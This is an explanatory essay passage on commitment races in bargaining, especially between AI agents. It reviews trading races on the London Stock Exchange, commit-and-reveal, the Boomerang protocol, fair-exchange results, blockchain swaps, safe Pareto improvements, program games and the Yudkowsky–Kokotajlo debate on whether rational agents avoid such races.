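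DiGiovanni assumed that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. He left out reputation and the choices of the people who build the agents. The model lists the decisions such agents would face but doesn't predict how often they would clash.

Clashes depend on how long an agent takes to verify a commitment as well as how quickly it can make one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If each needs time to verify the other's commitment, both may lock in 60 per cent before either finds out. Suppose each commits at a random moment within the same second and verification takes a tenth of a second. In 19 per cent of cases, both will commit before either can verify what the other has done. If both commit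 within the first tenth of a second, this will happen every time.

Verifying a commitment may well take longer than making it. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that proving a small language model had run as promised made the model 10 to 20 times slower.

The agents could make their demands conditional, so that each drops its demand for 60 per cent if it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this is enough. If Bob can see that Alice will back down in a clash, he has a reason to create one, so Alice may prefer to make her demand unconditional.

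### Races on the stock exchange

Programs already race one another in financial markets. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trader has offered to sell shares at £10.00 when news makes them worth £10.05. The trader hurries to cancel the offer while other traders hurry to accept it, and whoever's message the exchange processes first gets the 5 pence a share.

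Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured these races with data from the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market records include only successful orders, but Aquilina and colleagues obtained all the messages that traders sent about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. They identified races by finding clusters of attempts at the same price, some successful and some too late.

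Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day on average, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put it ahead. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

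Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races to trade shares were worth about $5 billion a year worldwide. Other investors bear much of the cost, because traders who may lose these races protect themselves by offering everyone worse prices. Ending the races would reduce this cost of trading by about 17 per cent.

Faster technology doesn't end the races between traders. One company spent an estimated $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip for messages between Chicago and New York from 16 thousandths of a second to 13, and microwave links soon made it obsolete. Traders also race to profit from price gaps between a Chicago futures contract and a New York fund that track the same share index. Between 2005 and 2011, the time these chances lasted fell from 97 thousandths of a second to 7, but the typical profit from each hardly changed.

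*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim) proposes replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect sealed orders for, say, a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and find one price at which supply meets demand. In the example, the seller would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the buyers' competing bids would push the price up to about £10.05, and the seller would lose little. Being 10 millionths of a second faster would matter only if the news came in the last 10 millionths of a second before the auction closed, which would happen about one time in 10,000.

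A similar rule could treat all bargaining commitments that arrive within an interval as simultaneous, so that neither agent could win by committing slightly earlier within it. In a market with many traders, an order that finds no match can wait for the next auction. But two agents that each demand 60 per cent in the same interval have made incompatible commitments, like Schelling's letter writers. The rule would also have to cancel both commitments or draw lots to decide whose counts as first.

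Simultaneous commitments can do harm even without a race. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) describes a game in which every stable outcome has a welfare score of 6 if neither side can commit. When both sides commit at the same time, an outcome that scores at most 5 also becomes stable. Because one side's commitment stays fixed whatever the other does, it can make the other's better options less attractive.

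### Sealing an offer without a clerk

Agents can seal their offers without handing them to anyone. The method, called commit-and-reveal, uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint from the text, but it is practically impossible to recover the text from the fingerprint or to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

Each agent adds a long random number to its offer and publishes the fingerprint of the two together. Once both fingerprints are out, the agents reveal their offers and random numbers, and each checks that the other's offer and number produce the published fingerprint. Without the random number, an opponent could calculate the fingerprint of every whole-dollar offer up to $1 million and see which one matches.

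Neither agent can now change its offer after seeing the other's. But both offers become known even if they don't cross, whereas the clerk in a settlement escrow would keep them secret. An agent that sees the other's offer first can also refuse to reveal its own. The agents could discourage this by each posting a deposit that it forfeits if it doesn't reveal its offer, but someone then has to hold the deposits.

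Agents can also use commit-and-reveal to run the kind of random draw that made taking turns fair in advance. Each agent seals a 0 or a 1. If the digits match, Alice goes first, and otherwise Bob does. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other can't influence the result. The weakness is the same, because whoever learns the result first can walk away if it lost.

### The Boomerang protocol

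Boomerang, a proposed protocol for commitments, uses sealed decisions to give each agent a last chance to back out. Agents would publish their commitments on a shared system that records the order in which they arrive. This could be an international body or a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The protocol has three main rules:

- Every commitment is tentative for a fixed period after publication, and nobody can shorten that period.
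- Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it. The agent opens the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns it early can cancel the commitment, so an agent gains nothing by showing it to its opponent.
- An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's only if the other commitment's tentative period ends first. In effect, the later committer may react to the earlier one, but not the reverse.

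The proposal illustrates this with a game of Chicken. Each driver loses 100 if both dare. A driver who dares while the other swerves gains 10, and a driver who swerves runs into a bush and loses 20. The tentative period is one minute, and the drivers have three minutes before they would crash.

After one second, Alice publishes a commitment to dare. Bob publishes the same commitment a second later, before seeing hers. If the commitments were final, Alice and Bob would crash. Under Boomerang, both have most of a minute to notice the clash and seal their decisions. The table shows what Bob gets from each possible decision.

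| Bob's sealed decision | If Alice keeps her commitment | If Alice withdraws and swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep his commitment | −100 | 10 |
| Withdraw and swerve | −20 | −20 |
| Withdraw only if Alice keeps hers | −20 | 10 |

Whatever Alice does, the conditional decision is at least as good for Bob as either alternative, and she can't react to his choice because she doesn't see it in time. Alice can work this out, so she keeps her commitment. When they open their decisions, hers becomes binding and Bob's is withdrawn automatically. They avoid a crash, and she gains 10 while he loses 20.

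Alice must still consider whether Bob is reckless. With these payoffs, she does better to stand firm only if she thinks the chance that he will dare regardless is below 27 per cent. An agent could therefore benefit from a reputation for never backing down. Making all the agents anonymous would prevent this, but it would also remove any reputation for fairness.

Another rule lets the agents improve on a hasty result. Suppose Bob proposes that they both stop, and offers to publicly call Alice the braver driver and pay her 1. She would then get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. Alice won't withdraw her commitment without a guarantee, so Bob can let her make the withdrawal conditional on his later decision to go through with the offer.

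Boomerang makes losing the race to publish first much less dangerous, because an agent that didn't see its rival's commitment in time can still back out. Agents still have a reason to race, since the winner gets the better result. A random draw among commitments that arrive close together would remove the reward for being slightly faster.

The protocol's inventor thinks the hardest part is getting everyone to use it. An agent that can make a binding commitment elsewhere can skip the tentative period. The shared system would have to be so easy to use and so widely adopted that outside commitments carried less weight. Its users could punish those commitments, but punishing hurts the punisher too, so each user would prefer to leave it to the others.

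An agent could also cheat through a proxy. Bob could announce that he will dare, and pay a reliable intermediary to seal and submit that decision for him. Only the intermediary would know the random number, so nobody else could prove what the decision was and cancel it. But Alice would have good reason to believe Bob's announcement, so she would again have to treat his commitment as fixed.

### Why messages alone are not enough

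Boomerang needs a shared system to record and enforce commitments. Without one, no fixed procedure for exchanging messages can guarantee that two agents that don't trust each other will sign a contract fairly. The computer scientists Even and Yacobi showed this in 1980, and Pagnia and Gärtner later proved a similar result for exchanges in general.

To see why, suppose Alice and Bob take turns sending messages to swap signatures. Neither has the other's signature at the start, so some message must be the first to give one of them a complete signature. If Alice sent that message, Bob now has her signature. Sending it told Alice nothing new, so she still doesn't have his, and Bob can stop replying.

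Faster or more reliable messages don't help, because a program can stop even in the tiny gap between messages. An agent can't hold back a digital file once it has sent it, whereas each side on the Glienicke Bridge could hold back its man. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner add in *Fair Exchange* that if there is no limit on how long a message may take, an agent waiting for a reply can't tell whether the network is slow or the other side has quit.

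Agents can reduce the danger by exchanging their commitments piece by piece, as in Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues' *A Fair Protocol for Signing Contracts*. At any point, one side may be slightly ahead, but the protocol keeps that side's advantage within set limits. Schelling's instalments and staged prisoner exchanges work in much the same way.

Some gradual protocols also require the two sides to have similar computing power. Suppose each side reveals the secret key to its signature one binary digit at a time. Either side can stop early and find the other's remaining digits by trying every combination. Each missing digit doubles the work, so an agent with 1,000 times as much computing power can stop about ten digits earlier than its opponent. This is a serious weakness if a large AI system is bargaining with a small one.

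### Keeping the third party in reserve

A trusted third party can solve the problem by holding both items in escrow, but it then has to handle every exchange, which could slow down agents that make thousands of deals a second.

Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol for exchanging signatures, which uses the third party only if one side cheats or crashes. In a typical exchange of this kind, Alice first sends Bob her encrypted signature with a proof that the third party could decrypt it. Bob checks the proof and sends his signature, and Alice replies with an unencrypted copy of hers. If she doesn't reply, Bob takes the encrypted version to the third party, which gives him her signature and makes sure she has his. If Bob goes silent after her first message, Alice can ask the third party to cancel the exchange, and it will then refuse to decrypt her signature for him.

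Honest agents can therefore deal at full speed. As with an arbitration clause, being able to call on a third party makes cheating pointless, even if nobody ever calls on it. But the third party still has to be honest, and the agents must be able to reach it when something goes wrong.

The third party must also be able to remedy a failed exchange, and Pagnia and colleagues describe three ways to do so. The third party may be able to produce the missing item itself, as with an encrypted signature, or revoke what one side has already received, such as a card payment. Otherwise it can only compensate the victim. None of these remedies would undo the harm if one side had promised not to attack and then attacked.

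Like any escrow holder, the third party can act only on what it can check. Pagnia and colleagues note that the third party can't formally test a claim such as "high performance". If each side supplies its own checking program, Alice's program could secretly send her a copy of Bob's item and then report that the item had failed the test. The third party can block this by running such programs in an environment that allows no outside communication.

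### Swaps on a blockchain

A blockchain can run agreed programs as well as keep records, so no single company has to hold the goods. But using a blockchain doesn't by itself make a trade fair. *Fair Exchange in the blockchain* (2023) points out that if Alice simply sends Bob her coins, he can keep them and send nothing back. It proposes having the computers that run the blockchain act together as the trusted third party.

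In a common kind of swap, Alice holds coins on one blockchain and Bob holds coins on another. Alice chooses a secret number and publishes its fingerprint. She locks her coins in a program that pays Bob if he presents the secret within 48 hours and otherwise returns them to her. Bob then locks his coins in a similar program on the other blockchain, which pays Alice if she presents the secret within 24 hours. To collect his coins, Alice has to reveal the secret on that blockchain. Bob sees it and uses it to collect hers. If she never reveals it, both get their own coins back.

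The blockchains serve as the third party here, as the Bank of England and Algeria did in 1981. The deadlines differ so that Bob has time to act even if Alice waits until the last moment. He could still lose his coins if congestion or an attack kept him from using the secret before his deadline.

Alice also gets a free option. After Bob locks his coins, she has up to 24 hours to decide whether to complete the swap, and he can't withdraw during that time. Suppose each side's coins are worth $10,000, and by the deadline Bob's are equally likely to rise to $11,000 or fall to $9,000. If Alice completes the swap only when they rise, she gains $500 on average and Bob loses $500. If abandoning the swap meant forfeiting a deposit of more than $1,000, she would do better to complete it even when they fall. A shorter deadline would also help, because prices would have less time to move.

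The operators of the computers that run a blockchain also choose the order of transactions, and they may use this power for their own benefit. Sun and colleagues describe how an operator can see a pending trade, work out its effect and insert their own trade just before it. They expect AI agents to compete to commit first in similar ways, for example by flooding a network so that a rival's commitment doesn't get through. A shared ledger can settle which agent committed first, but agents may then compete for access to the ledger.

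### A milder fallback

Locked coins can go back to their owners if a swap fails, but a failed negotiation may end in a fight. Splitting the pie evenly after a clash would preserve all of it, but would also make committing more tempting, as the example with q = 0.8 showed. A safe Pareto improvement is meant to reduce the damage without making committing more tempting. The two sides agree in advance to replace their dispute with a milder version in which every outcome is at least as good for both as the one it replaces, and better for at least one side in at least one case. They can agree to this without agreeing on who would have won the original dispute.

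*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two parties that would otherwise go to war over territory but instead hold a lottery for it. Each party's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war. This works if they agree on those chances.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, designed a method that doesn't require such agreement. In their example, two countries dispute a sea route that melting ice has opened, and each can send its navy or merely announce a claim. The countries first agree on a list of what they will do for each possible pair of choices. Each then secretly writes down its choice instead of acting on it, and both do what the list prescribes for that pair. If both write "navy", a lottery decides between war and joint control. A court or another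 outside observer can check afterwards that they followed the list.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives figures for a version of Chicken, with A's result first.

| What the players choose | Original game | Milder version |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
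| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra gains come from an option B would normally never use, which is to concede completely. A then gets 8 and B gets nothing. B would do better by swerving, but the total of 8 is more than the 6 they share in the other peaceful outcomes. In the milder version, if A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A pays B 3. If both write "dare", a lottery gives a 5 in 12 chance of a crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each.

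The players could avoid the crash entirely, but if a clash simply led to 3 each and nothing else changed, both would always dare. In the milder version, every payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the balance between risk and reward stays the same. In both the original and the milder version, daring is the better choice only if a player thinks the chance that the other will dare is less than one in six.

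The method depends on the players treating both versions alike. This is a reasonable assumption for agents that care only about average results, but others may become bolder when a clash does less damage.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found a way to use an outside investor. Suppose B can't concede, so no peaceful outcome is worth more than 6 in total. The players agree that if both write "dare", they will swerve and together pay the investor 24, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. They sell the investor the right to this payment in advance. If the investor expects each player to dare one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and each player gains about 0.33 whatever happens. The price must stay hidden, for instance in escrow, until the players have chosen, because they could infer from it what the investor expects them to do.

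The players may have several milder versions to choose from and can disagree about which to adopt. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made improvements available more often but also made it harder to agree on one.

DiGiovanni and colleagues found a partial answer for programs that can read one another's code. Each program first makes its usual demand. If the demands clash, each proposes better outcomes, and the programs accept one that both have proposed. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between two people. One time is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite time, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. With renegotiation, the assistants can fall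 back on the third time without either weakening its initial demand.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each side will be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee everyone the worst result they could get from an efficient deal, which is 1 in this example. They also proved that renegotiation can't guarantee more. The main assumption is that each side is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

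A milder fallback may still encourage higher demands if agents choose their demands knowing that a clash will do less damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to accept a milder fallback only from opponents who don't demand more because of it. Researchers haven't settled how an agent could check this. An agent that has locked itself into a rigid policy may not be able to adopt a milder fallback.

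### Why the faster agent might agree

An agent that is sure of committing first has little reason to accept a batch auction or a random draw, just as the firms that win trading races profit from keeping the present system. It has more reason to agree if it might clash with its opponent instead. In the original Chicken game above, an agent gains 5 by winning the race, loses 9 in a clash, and gains 3 on average from a fair draw for first place. An agent that expects either to win or to clash should prefer the draw if it thinks the chance of a clash is above one in seven. A more confident agent could still accept the milder version, since it keeps its 5 when it wins and loses only 2 in a clash. Its opponent can give it more reason to agree by refusing to look at commitments made outside the agreed system, which makes a head start less valuable and a clash more likely. Like arbitration clauses,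 these rules are easier to agree on before either agent knows which of them will be faster.

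## What changes when the bargainers can predict each other?

Sealing an offer keeps an opponent from reading it, but the opponent may still be able to predict it. An AI opponent could do this if both agents are copies of the same model, or if it can run the other agent's program on the same facts. Weaker clues may also help. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that agents may be able to question each other from outside, or may know only that they belong to the same family of models.

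### Predicting a sealed bid

In the earlier sealed-bid example, a buyer with v = 0.8 and a seller with c = 0.2 trade at 0.5. If the seller can predict his bid of about 0.617, she can ask for exactly that, so the midpoint, which sets the price, is also about 0.617. Her gain then rises from 0.30 to about 0.42 and his falls from 0.30 to about 0.18, even though nobody opened his offer early.

The buyer can benefit from this if he knows that she will predict him. She will match any bid above her cost, so his bid now sets the price. He thinks her cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so a bid of b succeeds with probability b and gains him (0.8 − b) × b on average. That is highest at b = 0.4, so he bids 0.4. She predicts this bid and, if her cost is below 0.4, can do no better than match it.

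| Situation | Buyer's bid | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Buyer's average gain across all possible sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither predicts the other | 0.617 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.151 |
| Seller predicts, buyer doesn't know | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.113 |
| Seller predicts, buyer knows | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.160 |

The seller would now be better off if she couldn't predict him, or if he believed she couldn't. Some trades are also lost. If every buyer bid half his value, buyers and sellers would capture 75 per cent of the possible gains from trade, down from 84 per cent.

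The seller needs to know both the buyer's value and the buyer's bidding rule to predict the bid exactly. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's model, the seller knows the rule, but sealing the bid still protects the buyer because the seller doesn't know the buyer's value. An agent with public code can therefore keep its offers secret as long as it can hide the private facts they depend on.

### First in reasoning

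The buyer who bids 0.4 has the advantage of going first, even if the seller submitted her price an hour earlier. She fits her price to the bid she predicts, and he knows it, so his bid works like a commitment she has already seen.

The same thing happens in the game of Chicken. Suppose A can predict B perfectly and B knows this. B decides to drive straight, A foresees it and swerves, and A gets 1 while B gets 3 because A is the better predictor. A might do better by refusing to predict B, as long as B knows it has refused, just as Alice did when she blocked news of Bob's commitments. B can put more pressure on A by using a program that demands more from any opponent that has examined it.

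But B may refuse to predict A for the same reason. They are then back in the ordinary game, where each does better by driving straight if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to do so. If both think this, they will crash.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that such agents at least need not hurry, because an agent can think for as long as it likes provided it commits before it simulates its opponent. The post also proposed a penalty for demands that overlap. If each side asks for 51 per cent of a pie, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point its own final share falls below 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so an overlap of 2 points wastes 6. If both asked for 60 per cent under an equivalent rule, each would keep only 20.

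The post's author later reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception and yield to any opponent that committed itself without knowing about the exception. This would spare the agent some pointless fights without encouraging bullies, because it would apply only to opponents who hadn't known about it. But if enough agents made the exception, blindly committing to a huge demand would be advantageous after all. The author also came to doubt that an agent could think carefully about what to commit to without imagining its opponent.

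### A predictable arbitrator

Prediction helps more in final-offer arbitration. The gap formula implies that the two offers meet if both sides can predict the arbitrator exactly. Both sides then expect the same award, which removes the misplaced optimism that Dickinson blamed for many disputes.

But choosing the arbitrator now amounts to choosing the award. Suppose both sides know that the five available arbitrators would award 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The union wants 110 and the employer wants 90, so they can race to commit to an arbitrator as they might have raced to commit to a wage. Taking turns striking names from the list would settle this. The union would strike 90 and then 95, the employer would strike 110 and then 105, and the arbitrator who favours 100 would remain. But the two sides may then fight over who is on the list, because a list running from 100 to 120 would lead to an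 award of 110.

Naming the arbitrator in a contract avoids much of this fight if neither side yet knows which bias would help it. An arbitrator that is a program needs further protection, because a party that can run a copy could test thousands of arguments on it and present the one that moves the award furthest in its favor.

### Programs that read each other

Agents can also use prediction to make conditional commitments. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. His construction uses a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*).

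In the car sale, both sides could submit the same program, which pays or ships if the other program is identical and otherwise holds back. Each side then gains $2,000. A seller who wants to keep both the car and the money has to submit a different program, but then the two programs don't match and the buyer's won't pay. The seller gets nothing by cheating, and the same is true of the buyer, so neither side has a reason to change its program.

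Even without an escrow company to hold the money, the agents still depend on something outside themselves. Each must be sure that the program it reads is the one that will act, and that the other side can't replace it at the last moment. The rules of a program game assume this. In practice, that assurance might require a shared ledger or a trusted computer, for the same reason that messages alone can't guarantee a fair exchange of signatures.

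Kalai and colleagues generalised the idea in 2010. In their commitment games, each player chooses a commitment device, which sets out how the player will respond to each device the other might choose. Two players who each promise "I will if you will" could end up waiting for each other. The devices avoid this because each responds to the other player's choice of device, not to the action that device produces. The National Popular Vote compact works similarly, since each state's promise depends on other states adopting substantially the same text.

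A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is much stricter than the compact. If two people wrote programs with the same purpose that differed by a single space, the programs would not cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one agent written in C++ and another in Python.

One remedy is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit such a program if its proofs are sound. Two of these programs will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, which follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of P exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. The programs' system of logic can itself prove that if P is provable, then P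 is true. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove this can also prove P, so the proof exists and both programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues recount an earlier result that this still works when the programs can search only for proofs up to some maximum length, as long as the maximum is large enough.

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, so Cooper and colleagues studied programs that simulate their opponents instead. A simple version cooperates unconditionally 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies its move. If the opponent is the same kind of program, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 19 simulations on average, when one program cooperates unconditionally. A seller in the car sale who always cheats such a buyer gains $8,000 only 5 per cent of the time, or $400 on average, which is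 less than the $2,000 from an honest sale.

This version doesn't work with three players. A program that simulates both opponents starts two simulations, each of these starts two more, and the process may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solved the problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which the programs use to decide when to stop. They also proved that without a shared source of randomness, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's construction can.

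*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents write their strategies as readable code, which language models can interpret. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language models reach approximate equilibria in games played with such code. Agents may not need to understand each other completely to cooperate. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, each program received only a partial description of its opponent. When the descriptions revealed more, more cooperation was stable, and more of it survived as successful programs spread at the expense of others.

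All of this works well when the agents agree on what they want to achieve together, but it doesn't settle how to divide the gain. Tennenholtz proved that a program game can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to hold it down. In the car sale, that includes every price from $6,000 to $10,000, so the buyer and seller still compete over the price, now through the programs they submit. If the seller submits a program that trades only with a copy of itself, at $9,500, and the buyer submits one that trades only with a copy of itself, at $6,500, there is no sale.

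### Revealing private facts on conditions

Agents that can read each other's programs may still hide facts from each other. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds a way for agents to reveal such facts only to a partner that has made suitable commitments.

In the paper's main example, two countries dispute a territory. Country A doesn't know whether Country B's army is strong or weak. B could let A's inspectors see the army, but the inspectors would also discover B's weak point, and A could then make a sneak attack there.

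Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each country, and each would suffer losses of 10 in a war. B would win 80 per cent of the time if strong and 20 per cent if weak, so war is worth 70 to a strong B and 10 to a weak one. A thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that B is strong, so its best offer is 10, which a weak B accepts and a strong B rejects. A strong B would like to prove its strength and get a better offer. But if the proof would expose B to a successful sneak attack, and B would lose 30 in that attack, even an offer of 80 would leave it with only 50, so it fights instead.

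With Di Giovanni and Clifton's devices, B opens its bases to inspectors only if A's device has committed A to give B 80 if B is strong, and not to use what the inspectors learn for an attack. Otherwise, B reveals nothing.

| | A and B if B is strong | A and B if B is weak | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 10, 70 (war) | 90, 10 | 74 |
| Conditional inspection | 20, 80 | 90, 10 | 76 |

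Di Giovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any efficient outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as it would be if the other punished it for refusing. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit doesn't apply because a party can withhold the truth but can't lie about it. Under Chatterjee and Samuelson's rules, a buyer with value v = 0.6 and a seller with cost c = 0.4 miss a worthwhile trade. With conditional disclosure, they could reveal both values and trade at 0.5.

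The result depends on being able to verify both the private facts and the other side's device. Like Tennenholtz's theorem, it allows many outcomes. A device that gives 75 to a strong B would also prevent war and leave both countries better off, so they may still disagree about which devices to use.

### Inspecting and then forgetting

Sometimes an agent can't decide whether to make a deal until it has seen the other side's information. The economist Kenneth Arrow described why this makes information hard to sell. A buyer won't pay for a secret before seeing it, and has no reason to pay afterward.

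In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) propose that an AI agent read a secret that is for sale, decide whether to buy it, and delete it if there is no deal. The agent would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip would prove to both sides which program is running. Schlegel and Sun apply the same idea to war. Each country would send a general to inspect the other's weapons, and the generals would negotiate and then forget what they had seen.

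A promise to forget can benefit the side that forgets. Suppose a customer might buy one pill from the same shop on each of two days, and the shop thinks the most he will pay for a pill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A shop that remembers him charges 0.3 on the first day and doubles the price on the second if he bought. The customer foresees this, so he doesn't buy on the first day if the most he will pay is between 0.3 and 0.6. The shop earns 0.45 on average. If it forgets him overnight, it can charge 0.5 on both days and earn 0.5 on average.

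A settlement escrow also protects information when there is no deal, but it does so by never showing it to the other side.

| Method | What the other side sees before a deal | What it still knows if there is no deal | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement escrow | Nothing | That the offers didn't match | The neutral agent |
| Conditional disclosure | Private facts, once its commitments meet the conditions | Nothing that the other side withheld | The proof of the facts and commitments |
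| Conditional Recall | Whatever its agent needs to inspect | That its agent inspected the information and made no deal | The chip and the program running on it |

The escrow's secrecy is enough if the parties already know what they would accept. It doesn't help a country that must inspect the other side's army before deciding what to offer. Conditional disclosure allows that inspection, but the inspectors keep what they learn, so the inspected side has to rely on the promise not to misuse it. Conditional Recall describes deleting the information instead, though the failure to make a deal still reveals something, as it does with an escrow.

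Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have extracted secrets from protected chips by measuring the timing of operations or patterns of memory use. Prediction creates a further weakness, because deleting the agent's copy of a secret does not protect it if one side can work it out from what it already knows about the other.

Forgetting can also help a bargainer get a better price. In one of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a carpet seller asks for $10,000, a buyer offers $4,000, and each waits for the other to give in. The buyer keeps forgetting how long he has waited, so he can't be worn down. The seller sees this and concedes. Only the buyer has this ability in the example. If both had it, each would have reason to use it, and they might never agree.

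### Can good reasoning replace an institution?

Some writers think sufficiently rational agents would not need such devices to avoid a commitment race. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in reply to Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem*. Suppose he and another agent are dividing $10, and he thinks $5 each is fair. If the other agent demands $6 and will otherwise leave both with nothing, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. However early the other agent committed, it then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for $5.

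| Demand | Highest chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Accepter's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

This policy makes Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which have different formulas for fair shares, fail to agree less often. If one honestly thinks it deserves $6 and the other thinks $5 is fair, they fail to reach a deal roughly one time in six instead of every time.

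But an agent loses almost nothing by making a greedy demand, so it gains overall if even a few opponents are pushovers who accept anything. Suppose 80 per cent of an agent's opponents are fair, 10 per cent are pushovers and 10 per cent are greedy agents that always insist on $9. Fair agents and pushovers split evenly with each other, and two greedy agents get nothing when they meet.

| How often fair agents accept a demand for $9 | Greedy agent's average | Fair agent's average |
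|---|---|---|
| 55% | $4.86 | $4.56 |
| 40% | $3.78 | $4.54 |
| Never | $0.90 | $4.50 |

Fair agents can make greed unprofitable here by refusing more often. This costs them little, because accepting would leave them with only $1. Refusing would cost them much more if failing to agree led to a fight that cost each side $10. A fair agent that never accepted would then average $3.50, compared with $4.60 for one that always accepted. Refusing deters only opponents that consider the risk of refusal before they bind themselves.

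Kokotajlo accepted that agents who reasoned as Yudkowsky does would probably handle such cases well. But he doubted that the AI systems people build would all reason better than the purely consequence-driven agents in his post. Their builders might design them around a standard textbook account of rationality, or a system might reason badly early on and commit itself before it learned to reason better. He was still fairly optimistic, and expected advanced AI systems to cooperate better than people do.

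This reply seems fair, since Yudkowsky described how an agent should reason and Kokotajlo was asking how real agents will. People already do some of what Yudkowsky recommends, but the refusals in Chlaß and Miettinen's plain ultimatum game did not quickly end greedy offers.

Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that anyone knew a general solution. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general theory of decision-making. He thought the answer might even be that everyone tries to win the race as cleverly as possible.

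A small change to the game supports Dai's doubt. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units of computing power, and B can't use more than 50. Bargaining theory has two standard answers. The Nash solution gives each agent 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each could use, so A gets about 67 and B gets 33. If A insists on 67 and B thinks 50 is fair, then under Yudkowsky's policy B refuses at least a quarter of the time. To calculate a fair share, agents also need to know what the prize is worth to each side, which a buyer and seller usually hide from each other.

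DiGiovanni raised a different objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). A fair agent sets its policy without regard to the other side's demand, because otherwise the other side could exploit it. It hopes the other side will then adjust. But an exploiter can reason the same way. Expecting many agents to give in to a fixed demand, it may commit to a high one regardless of anyone's fairness policy, and when it meets a fair agent, neither adjusts.

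Yudkowsky answered arguments of this kind by saying that sufficiently smart agents would not compete to be the one that the other adjusts to. If an opponent did, he would refuse to adjust, and no amount of cleverness would help the opponent. An exploiter that expects to meet such agents therefore has a good reason not to bind itself. But that does not help against an exploiter that has already bound itself because it expected to meet agents that would give in.

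The argument would be stronger if all capable agents reasoned alike, so that each could expect the others to choose fairness when it did. DiGiovanni thought this unlikely. Two agents can share a theory of rational choice but describe the situation differently or rely on different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different histories may learn different methods.

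It is also not enough for agents to follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything about their opponent. This would stop them from regretting a hasty commitment that overlooked something obvious. But if two such agents ignore each other's demands, they are playing Chicken again, and each may expect the other to swerve.

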